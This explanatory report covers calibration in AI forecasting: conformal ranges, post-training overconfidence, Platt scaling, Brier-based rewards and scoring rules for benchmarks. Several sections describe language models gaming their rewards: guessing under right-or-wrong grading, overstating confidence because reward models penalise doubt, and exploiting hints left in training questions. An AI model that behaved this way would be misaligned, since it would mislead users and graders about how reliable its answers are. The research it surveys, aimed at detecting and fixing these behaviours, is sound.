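Conformal prediction is a way to correct ranges using past errors, whatever model produced them. Suppose a forecaster has 19 past forecasts and wants 90% ranges:

1. For each past forecast, measure how far the true value fell outside the range. If it fell inside, count the distance to the nearest end as a negative number.
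2. Sort the 19 results and take the 18th smallest.
3. Move both ends of the next range outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

If the next case is like the earlier ones, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when ranked with theirs. In 18 of those places it is no larger than the chosen amount, so the new range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value. This holds even if the original model is poor, though the ranges will then need to be very wide.

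The guarantee depends on the new case being like the old ones, and under distribution shift it isn't. If all 19 forecasts came from weeks when admissions were falling steadily, their errors are a poor guide to the week when admissions start to rise. The guarantee is also only an average over all cases, so it can hold even when ordinary weeks are making up for bad ones.

An adaptive version changes the width as results come in. If $\alpha$ is the share of misses the forecaster will accept, $\alpha_t$ is the share the current range aims for, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, then

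$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

With a target miss rate $\alpha$ of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.05, one miss raises the next range's nominal coverage from 90% to 94.5%, and each success lowers it by half a percentage point. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate close to 10% even when conditions change. However, the range may sometimes become infinitely wide, and the method doesn't guarantee 90% coverage in any particular week.

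The correction also comes late, because a range can widen only after a miss. If a team makes a four-week forecast just before an epidemic turns, it must wait four weeks to score that forecast. In the meantime it will issue three more weekly forecasts, all with ranges based on errors from before the turn.

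## Why do models overstate their confidence, and can it be corrected?

Language models learn fairly good calibration from predicting text, but the training that then turns them into assistants makes it worse. Developers can repair much of the damage by adjusting the probabilities a model outputs or by rewarding well-calibrated confidence during training. These remedies have mostly worked on questions similar to those used to develop them, and some have made calibration worse on a different set of questions.

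### What predicting text teaches

In the first stage of training, a language model's penalty is the logarithmic score of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose 300 of 1,000 similar news sentences continue with "rose" and 700 with "fell". The average penalty is 0.61 if the model gives "rose" a 30% probability, and 0.76 if it gives 10%. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so the model minimizes its average penalty by matching the real frequencies.

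However, these are frequencies in text. If newspapers predicted more recessions than occurred, a model that imitated newspapers perfectly would overestimate the risk of a recession.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training, using multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' answer probabilities was between 0.04 and 0.10 before post-training. After it, in the usual chat format, ECE was between 0.11 and 0.42, although accuracy had risen by about 5 percentage points on average. Post-training accounted for most of the increase in ECE, and the chat format added a little more. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE rose only from 0.06 to 0.11, while Gemma 3 4B's rose from 0.06 to 0.42, so the size of the increase seems to depend on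 how the developer trains the model.

Even before the later training, only the models' token probabilities were well calibrated. When the researchers asked the same untuned models to write their confidence as a percentage, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.17 and 0.52.

### How later training undoes it

Developers usually ask people to choose between two answers, then train a reward model to predict those choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently rated the version with the higher confidence score more highly, whether or not people had chosen the answer.

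The preference for confident answers seems to come more from a dislike of doubt than a liking for certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and statements with added doubt −1.86. The human raters were also biased against expressions of doubt but did not favour emphatic certainty. A model trained on these preferences learns to drop "I think" even when doubt is warranted.

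Reasoning models get further training on problems with checkable answers, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes, this reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it pushes confidence neither up nor down. But the model also loses no reward by guessing or claiming certainty. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" also encourage guessing.

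Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model this way on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, and its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Despite the lower ECE, the model's confidence had become useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The reported ECE of 0.37, Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.5 are exactly what a model would get if it said "100%" every time and was right 63% of the time. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

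### More confidence in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models are more confident in an answer because it is their own. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared as the model's own reply in one condition and in the user's message in the comparison condition.

Models were more confident in answers labelled as their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they wrote a percentage, 16 when the researchers used the probability of "true", and 27 when the models chose from a verbal scale. With written percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

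Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. This is easy to try, but their test exaggerates its benefit. The researchers proposed each question's four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration on such a set. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, moving the answer to the user's message lowered both average confidence and expected calibration error by about 18 points, as a uniform cut in confidence would. The change may not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones, and it could make a model underconfident on questions it usually gets right.

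### Does longer reasoning help?

The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. More reasoning usually improved the coverage of models' ranges in QuantSightBench, but He and colleagues found that reasoning tended to reinforce a model's initial opinion. Damani and colleagues cite work by Mei and colleagues, who found that reasoning models could become more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply, but could also improve their calibration by examining their own reasoning.

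The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Reasoning towards an answer tends to commit the model to it, whereas listing what could be wrong gives it grounds for doubt. When Damani and colleagues told their correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its expected calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on familiar questions and from 0.46 to 0.39 on new ones. These gains were small, and the model remained badly overconfident.

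### Forecasts that stay too close to 50%

Some forecasting systems are underconfident instead. *AIA Forecaster*, which describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that models "hedge too much" and gives two examples from OpenAI's o3. Asked whether a corporate bond index would rise over a month, o3 cited the fact that such indexes had risen in about 61% of past months, then lowered its estimate from 62% to 60%. Asked whether César Cielo would keep the 50-metre freestyle record, it calculated a better than 99% chance for any one week, then gave 97% to be safe.

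The system scored better when its developers moved its probabilities away from 50%, which is stronger evidence of underconfidence than either example. An estimate of 60% is close to the historical rate, and the month in the swimming question included the Paris Olympics, where a record was more likely to fall than in an ordinary week.

The system works in four steps:

1. Ten agents research the question separately, and each gives a probability.
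2. The program averages the ten.
3. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the agents and searches for facts that would settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the average only if it reports high confidence in the revision.
4. A fixed formula moves the result away from 50%.

On 498 ForecastBench questions, averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.118 for single forecasts to 0.114. Applying the formula to the average improved the score to 0.108, a larger gain than averaging produced.

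The developers suggest that training on human preferences causes the hedging, but they did not test this, and other researchers blame the same training for overconfidence. Averaging the agents' forecasts probably causes some of the hedging. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two agents each find a different piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they justify odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Agents built on the same model share much of their evidence, so the real effect should be smaller.

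The superforecasters' median forecasts on the same questions also improved when the researchers moved them away from 50%. This supports this explanation, because those forecasts did not involve a reward model. Dai and colleagues found overconfidence instead when they tested single forecasts from models without this setup. A developer therefore has to measure whether a system is overconfident or underconfident before correcting it.

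### Recalibrating the finished probability

The AIA Forecaster's formula is a form of Platt scaling. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If $p$ is the original probability and $p'$ the corrected one, then

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.386. Multiplying the log-odds by $a = 1.5$ and adding $b = 0$ gives 2.079, which corresponds to odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. The same correction moves 60% to 65% and 20% to 11%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Correcting overconfidence requires $a$ below 1; with $a = 0.5$, 80% becomes 67%. Changing $b$ shifts every forecast in the same direction, towards "yes" if $b$ is positive and "no" if it is negative.

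Platt scaling can repair calibration but cannot improve ranking. As long as $a$ is positive, a higher probability always stays higher after correction. Suppose a model gave 80% to an event that didn't happen and 70% to one that did. With $a = 1.5$ these become 89% and 78%. The order is still wrong, and AUROC stays the same because the order hasn't changed. Using a different $a$ for each subject could change the order between subjects, but not within one.

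The AIA Forecaster uses $a = \sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work. Its developers chose a fixed value to avoid fitting the correction to the questions they would use to test it. Fitting $a$ to the other questions in the same benchmark would have improved the score only slightly, from 0.1076 to 0.1071 (lower is better). When they fitted it on a different benchmark, the score was 0.1104, so about half of the correction's gain disappeared.

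### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81.

If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. For any given answer, this is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance, because the second term is then zero. The remaining term, $p^2$, is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving an answer it can be sure is wrong.

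The reward loses that protection if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier term. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right then earns an average of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* analyses a family of rewards that are highest for honest confidence but penalise overstatement less than understatement of the same size, whereas the Brier term penalises both equally.

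Damani and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model with each reward, on 20,000 questions from which they had sometimes removed the paragraphs needed for the answer:

| Training | Accuracy, familiar questions | ECE, familiar questions | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
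| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier term almost eliminated miscalibration on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. It also helped on new subjects, but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 is still large, and the researchers acknowledge that the model could be highly confident in several contradictory answers. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the accompanying written analysis of uncertainty. Without that analysis, ECE was 0.09 on familiar questions and 0.26 on new subjects.

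A separate model trained to judge the answers did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 and 0.24, but users would have to run two models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes another approach, DCPO, which trains the answer and the confidence separately because the two goals can conflict.

### Teaching models to know what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. They asked each trivia question in one conversation and, in another, asked whether the model knew the answer. The reward depended on both replies:

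| | Said it knew | Said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

Saying "no" earns an average of 1 whether the model's answer is right or wrong, while saying "yes" earns an average of $2p$, where $p$ is the model's chance of being right. The model should therefore say "yes" whenever $p$ is above 50%, and it can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

The training method was an evolution strategy. The program made many copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, scored each copy, and shifted the model's parameters towards the changes that scored well.

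The researchers measured the effect of the training with a version of d′ that compares how often a model claimed to know the answer when it was right and when it was wrong. Scores for five small open models rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. Without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95. These similar scores don't show that the small models can now tell their right answers from their wrong ones as well as the large models can, because the large models answered 85% and 93% of the questions correctly and their few errors may have been harder to spot.

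Although the training used only English trivia, Park and colleagues report gains on other question sets and in other languages. The models also got better at recognising whether they knew invented facts that the researchers had taught them beforehand, which makes it less likely that they had only learned which trivia topics sound familiar. But with this reward the models learn a single threshold at 50%, which is too coarse for a forecaster who must distinguish a 5% risk from a 20% one.

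### Training on resolved events

Forecasters need practice on questions whose answers were uncertain at the time. Events after a model's training cutoff provide this practice without a long wait. An early attempt, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), reported that its model was more accurate and better calibrated than the leading reasoning models of the time on 1,265 Polymarket questions.

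*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The researchers avoided yes-or-no questions because bad reasoning gets those right half the time, which makes the reward noisy. They also had to remove hints to the answer, since training with the hints left in made the forecasts worse, possibly because the model had learned to look for them.

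Their experiments also showed that the reward used by Damani and colleagues, on its own, discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions, probably because it gives so little for unlikely guesses. If the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, the average reward for giving it with 5% confidence is only 0.05², or 0.0025. Chandak and colleagues added a separate reward for accuracy, which makes the average reward for that guess about 20 times as large. The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, was competitive with much larger ones, and its calibration also improved on benchmarks outside forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that nobody has tested whether the model's gains extend to trading with real money or to expert tournaments.

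In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also improved after training on about 10,000 resolved questions with a Brier reward. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a Metaculus scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This put it slightly above the leading general models in the comparison. Without prepared research or forecasting tools, the model gained only 3 points. These scores combine calibration and discrimination, so they don't show how much each improved.

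In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to do its own research. During training, it forecast 1,028 events at several dates before each one resolved, and each forecast was rewarded according to its Brier score. The researchers then tested the model on 230 later events. Its Brier score, which adds the errors for all the options, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771, and a model trained on only one date per event scored 0.668.

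To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues gave models fixed sets of articles to read. With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Articles found by the trained model improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities. The trained model also scored 0.035 better with no articles.

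They also found that training can cause overconfidence even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. GRPO, a common training method for reasoning models, has the model answer a question several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The usual version then divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group, which makes some outcomes count less than they should.

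Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are all close to 80%. Under the Brier score, a small change in the forecast changes the reward four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The rewards are therefore four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, and dividing them by their spread cuts the relative weight of those cases to a quarter. Cases where the event happens should outweigh the others by 4 to 1, but after the division they outweigh them by 16 to 1, which pushes the forecast towards 94%. The imbalance grows as the forecast rises, so the forecast keeps moving towards certainty.

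In Ye and colleagues' tests, the division steadily made probabilities too extreme while accuracy stayed about the same, so tracking accuracy alone during training would not have revealed the problem. Chandak and colleagues also left out the division, as did the gpt-oss team.

### A correction that reads the question

Retraining is expensive, and users can't retrain most commercial models. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, built by Dai and colleagues, is a separate model with only about a billion parameters that corrects another model's forecasts without retraining it. It takes the question and the original forecast and outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, whose mean is the corrected forecast.

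The researchers trained the model on 7,824 Metaculus and Polymarket questions, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. Curves with the same average predict a single yes-or-no outcome equally well, so the model can't learn the curve's width from outcomes alone and needs the human forecasts.

On 1,614 later questions, the calibrator cut the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.104 to 0.027 and their Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. Platt scaling achieved most of this improvement, with an ECE of 0.034 and a Brier score of 0.129. Because the calibrator reads the question, it can also reorder the forecasts, and it raised their AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742. Its most distinctive benefit is that the width of the curve rose consistently with the size of the error, which the models' stated confidence did not. The corrected forecasts were still far worse than the human crowd's,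 which had a Brier score of 0.061.

### When future errors differ from past ones

A correction learned from old forecasts works only if new forecasts are wrong in the same way. Suppose events that a model rates as 80% likely happen 65% of the time, so its developer lowers those forecasts to 65%. If an update to the model then fixes its overconfidence, the correction will make those forecasts 15 percentage points too low.

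Dai and colleagues tested several remedies on later questions from the platforms they had used for fitting, and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table below shows ECE for two Qwen3 models. Isotonic regression is a more flexible correction that fits a series of steps instead of a smooth curve. The model trained on events is the one from *Future-as-Label* (2026) in the 32B columns and OpenForecaster-8B in the 8B columns.

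| Remedy | 32B, same platforms | 32B, Kalshi | 8B, same platforms | 8B, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.094 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.152 |
| Training on resolved events | 0.046 | 0.159 | 0.084 | 0.093 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.061 |

Every remedy helped on the original platforms, where the test questions resolved up to nine months after the first ones used for fitting. The corrections therefore still worked after a few ordinary months, but they failed on a different platform, Kalshi, where both simple corrections and the *Future-as-Label* training left the forecasts worse calibrated than no correction.

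The likely reason is that the Kalshi questions were of a different kind. The uncorrected models answered about 80% and 75% of questions correctly on the original platforms but only about 60% on Kalshi, so a correction fitted to the easier questions did not match the models' errors on Kalshi. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator may have done better because it could adjust each forecast to its question. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the calibrator's own developers and covers only one new platform.

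A correction that helps one model can also make another less accurate about its own confidence. When Dai and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the *Future-as-Label* model, which was already well calibrated on the original platforms, its ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.061. The rise is small, but applying the AIA Forecaster's correction, which makes forecasts more extreme, to an already overconfident model could do much more harm.

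None of these tests included a sudden change in the world, such as a war or a financial crisis. The closest evidence comes from weather forecasting, where Wessel and colleagues found that a correction fitted to past forecasts fixed an ensemble's ordinary spread but made it predict too many heat records.

Developers can refit a correction as new outcomes arrive, but they may be slow to notice that it has failed. Suppose the events that a system puts at 80% start to happen only 65% of the time. Among 30 such events, chance typically moves the observed frequency by about 7 points, so the 15-point drop would be just large enough to notice. If the events are linked, the developer needs more than 30, and for questions about next year's politics the first 30 outcomes could take a year to arrive.

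## How should graders score answers about uncertainty?

A grader should score a model's probability for an event with a proper scoring rule once the event resolves, and should check the model's claims about its own competence against its record on similar questions. Most popular benchmarks instead mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

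### What AI companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published descriptions of how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, says Claude's uncertainty should be calibrated to evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with official bodies. It also says Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has".

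Accuracy and honesty are separate standards for a stated probability. A model that wrongly believes an event has a 95% chance, and reports 95%, is honest but inaccurate. A grader needs outcomes to check accuracy, and some measure of the model's internal confidence to check honesty.

Askell and colleagues also rule out two easy ways of avoiding error. They call it "epistemic cowardice" to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people, and they tell Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

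In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should change what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could do serious harm. The Model Spec lists predictions among the sources of uncertainty. By default, models should use everyday phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only if the user or developer asks for them. A user who wants a forecast that anyone can score later therefore needs to ask for a number.

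The Model Spec also ranks the possible results of an answer, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

In OpenAI's examples, a model that is asked why one company wants to buy another commits a violation if it replies only that the reasons are speculation, because it could have passed on what news reports suggest. Replying to a hard mathematics problem with "This question is too hard for me" is also a violation, but admitting failure after real attempts is only a minor issue. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so some of the older wording may have changed.

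The ranking works for questions of fact but not for forecasts. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the answer is not a "hedged wrong answer", because 70% may have been the right probability.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who has no idea should still guess, because a guess might earn a point and can't lose one. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

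Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. Grading that counts only correct answers gives the first model 60 points and the second 70, even though the second also gave 30 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few special tests for made-up facts won't help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

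This argument about incentives does not show how strongly benchmarks affect the models that companies release. Damani and colleagues provide some evidence that the incentive matters in training. After they trained a small model with a right-or-wrong reward, its results matched those of a model that always claims certainty. Benchmarks act less directly, by influencing which version of a model developers keep.

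### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors and tell the model how many. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. A model that wants the best score should therefore answer when its confidence is above the threshold and decline when it is below. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but 2 is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.)

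At the 75% threshold, the model that answered "I don't know" to 40 questions still scores 60, while the model that guessed scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20.

Some human exams also penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues mention several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. A deduction of $k$ points corresponds to a threshold of $k/(1+k)$, so an exam that takes off a quarter of a point sets a threshold of only 20%, which is the success rate of a blind guess among five options. This removes the reward for blind guessing but still encourages candidates to answer when they are probably wrong.

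Some tests of AI systems also penalise errors. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the penalty for a wrong solution equalled the reward for a right one, so an attempt was worthwhile on average only if its chance of success was above 50%. In FutureSim, agents could score worse by forecasting than by making no forecasts.

Stating the threshold matters because the penalty for wrong answers determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores better. If the penalty is secret, a model may lose points simply because it guessed the penalty wrongly. Stating the threshold also lets the grader ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises. But this partly tests whether the model follows instructions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that GPT-4o used a much stricter cutoff than the one in its prompt, and a model like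 that could lose points even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. Their framework treats a biography with one wrong date as just as much an error as one that is entirely made up. They also note that models can express uncertainty in other ways, such as leaving out a doubtful detail or asking a question.

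The penalty for wrong answers causes a more serious problem for forecasts, because it cannot distinguish ignorance from chance. If the grader sets a threshold of 75%, a model asked whether a fair coin will land heads should decline to answer, even though no one could know more about the coin. It should also decline to say yes or no about any event with a chance between 25% and 75%, however well it has estimated that chance. Forecasts therefore need a score based on the probability itself.

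### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score gives that credit. If a forecaster believes an event has a chance $p$ but reports $q$, it expects a score of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster that believes an event has probability $p$ but reports $q$ expects a score of $(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$. The first term is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, and the second doesn't depend on $q$, so the forecaster minimizes its expected score by reporting $p$. If it believes the probability is 70%, it expects 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

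The threshold penalty and the Brier score are closely related. Suppose a grader runs the threshold test at every value of $t$ from 0 to 1 and multiplies the points by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$. A model with confidence $q$ answers whenever $t$ is below $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score is

$$\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = qc - \frac{q^2}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[c - (q-c)^2\right]$$

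This is exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train their model. The grader can therefore work out from a single stated confidence what the model should do at every threshold. If the model gives its best answer along with that confidence, the grader can also report both accuracy and calibration from the same test. This removes one objection to changing the benchmarks, that developers still want to know how many questions a model can get right when it has to guess.

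The logarithmic score is proper too. Its expected value is $-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q = p$. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize a dishonest or mistaken report, and the difference is greatest for rare events.

Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year and a model estimates the chance at 0.1%. The model has understated the risk tenfold, but this adds only 0.009², or about 0.00008, to its expected Brier score. Giving a fair coin a 50.9% chance of heads would add the same amount. Under the logarithmic score, the error about the dam adds about 0.014, nearly 90 times as much as the error about the coin.

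A grader who cares about rare disasters should prefer the logarithmic score. Its usual drawback is that one wrongly recorded outcome can dominate the total. The grader can limit the damage by capping the penalty, for example by treating any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. The score then doesn't reward accuracy about risks below that threshold, so the threshold should be lower than the smallest risk that matters to the user.

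### How prizes and skipped questions break the incentive

Under a proper score, forecasters get their best expected average by reporting the probabilities they believe, but this may not be the best strategy for a forecaster who wants to rank first.

Suppose ten forecasters all believe, correctly, that each of 100 independent events has a 70% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins the whole prize. If all ten report 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of winning. If one of them reports 71% every time, that forecaster wins outright when at least 71 of the events happen, a chance of about 46%. The exaggeration worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001 but more than quadruples the chance of winning. The other nine then have the same reason to move away from 70%. When the outcomes are linked, as with many questions about one election, larger exaggerations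 can improve a forecaster's chance of winning.

Metaculus lets bot makers compete for shares of a $50,000 pool each season, which gives them less reason to gamble than a single prize would. Honest reporting remains the best strategy if payments rise linearly with the score. But if forecasters below a cutoff get nothing, those just under it have little to lose by gambling.

Comparing forecasters with one another becomes a problem when only their rank counts. The Metaculus model leaderboard instead uses differences between two models' logarithmic scores. A model can't improve its expected difference by misreporting, because it has no influence over the other model's forecast.

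Forecasters can also improve an average by skipping hard questions. One solution is to compare each forecast with a reference, such as the historical frequency of similar events, and add up the improvements instead of averaging them. If the reference gives $b$ and the forecaster's honest probability is $p$, the forecaster expects to improve on the reference by

$$\left[(b-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] - p(1-p) = (b-p)^2$$

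Suppose graders score each answer against a reference forecast, give skipped questions zero, and add up the scores. A forecaster who trusts its own probability never expects a negative score from answering, so it gains nothing by skipping a question, even one about a coin toss. But it should skip questions on subjects where it has reason to think it does worse than the reference. If graders averaged the scores of answered questions instead, the forecaster could gain by answering only the few questions where it disagreed most with the reference.

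### Grading before the outcome

Some forecasts take years to resolve, but a developer may need a grade within a week. The quickest substitute for the outcome is a crowd's forecast. But if the grader only rewards closeness to the crowd's current forecast, a model scores best by copying it and loses points for using information the crowd lacks.

Scoring against a later crowd forecast reduces this problem. If the crowd revises its forecasts properly, its future forecast should on average equal the right probability today. For example, suppose a ceasefire has a 60% chance of lasting, and tomorrow's report is equally likely to move the crowd to 80% or 40%. A model that forecasts 60% today will be 20 points from tomorrow's crowd in both cases, for a squared error of 0.04. A model that forecasts 70% will have a squared error of 0.01 or 0.09, which averages 0.05. So a model still gets the best expected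 score by reporting its actual estimate, and the score is much less noisy than one based on whether the ceasefire lasts. ForecastBench's provisional scores for market questions already work this way.

A provisional grade that compares a model's forecast with the crowd's rewards the model for sharing the crowd's errors. For example, crowds have overestimated the chances of events in military conflicts. Once the outcome is known, the grader should replace the provisional grade with one based on what happened.

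Coherence checks need neither a crowd nor an outcome, but they are better for finding bad forecasts than for recognising good ones.

A grader can also check whether an answer's evidence justifies its departure from the base rate. Suppose 12 of 40 comparable ceasefires lasted six months, a rate of 30%, and the model gives a new ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting that long. That moves the odds from 3:7 to 7:3, a factor of about 5.4, so the model's evidence should be about 5.4 times as likely to appear before a ceasefire that lasts as before one that fails. A UN monitoring force might justify that shift, but a friendly speech by one of the leaders probably wouldn't.

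The grader should give credit for a sensible comparison and a good reason for departing from it, not for staying close to the historical rate. The forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 would have scored well under a rule that rewarded closeness to the historical rate. This part of the grade will always involve judgment, because people can disagree about which ceasefires are comparable.

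### Do the words match the model's own uncertainty?

Graders can also check, without knowing the outcome, whether a model's wording matches how much its answers vary. If a model writes "it is certain" but gives a different answer each time it is asked, the wording overstates its confidence.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They asked a model a question and told it to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when it was uncertain. Then they collected more answers to the same question, and a judge model counted how many contradicted each sentence in the first answer. If a quarter of them did, they put the model's confidence in that sentence at 75%. To find how much confidence "I think" stands for when a given model uses it, they averaged the model's confidence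 over all its sentences with that phrase.

This test is lenient, because a model that uses "perhaps" for things it is nearly sure of still passes if it does so consistently. Within one set of questions, the models were fairly consistent: the confidence behind a phrase typically differed from the phrase's usual value by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan took the usual value from a different set of questions, the gap grew for every model, to between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's gap rose from 11 to 26 points. A reader who knows what a model means by "probably" in trivia can't assume it means the same in medicine.

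The different phrases also stood for similar levels of confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread between phrases was only 8% of their average value. Small gaps are therefore weak evidence of careful wording, because a model whose repeated answers nearly always agree will have small gaps whatever words it uses.

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Leaving out sentences without a hedge lowered the average correlation between rankings from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not lower it for Qwen3-1.7B. For most of these models, a grader can learn much more from whether a sentence contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains.

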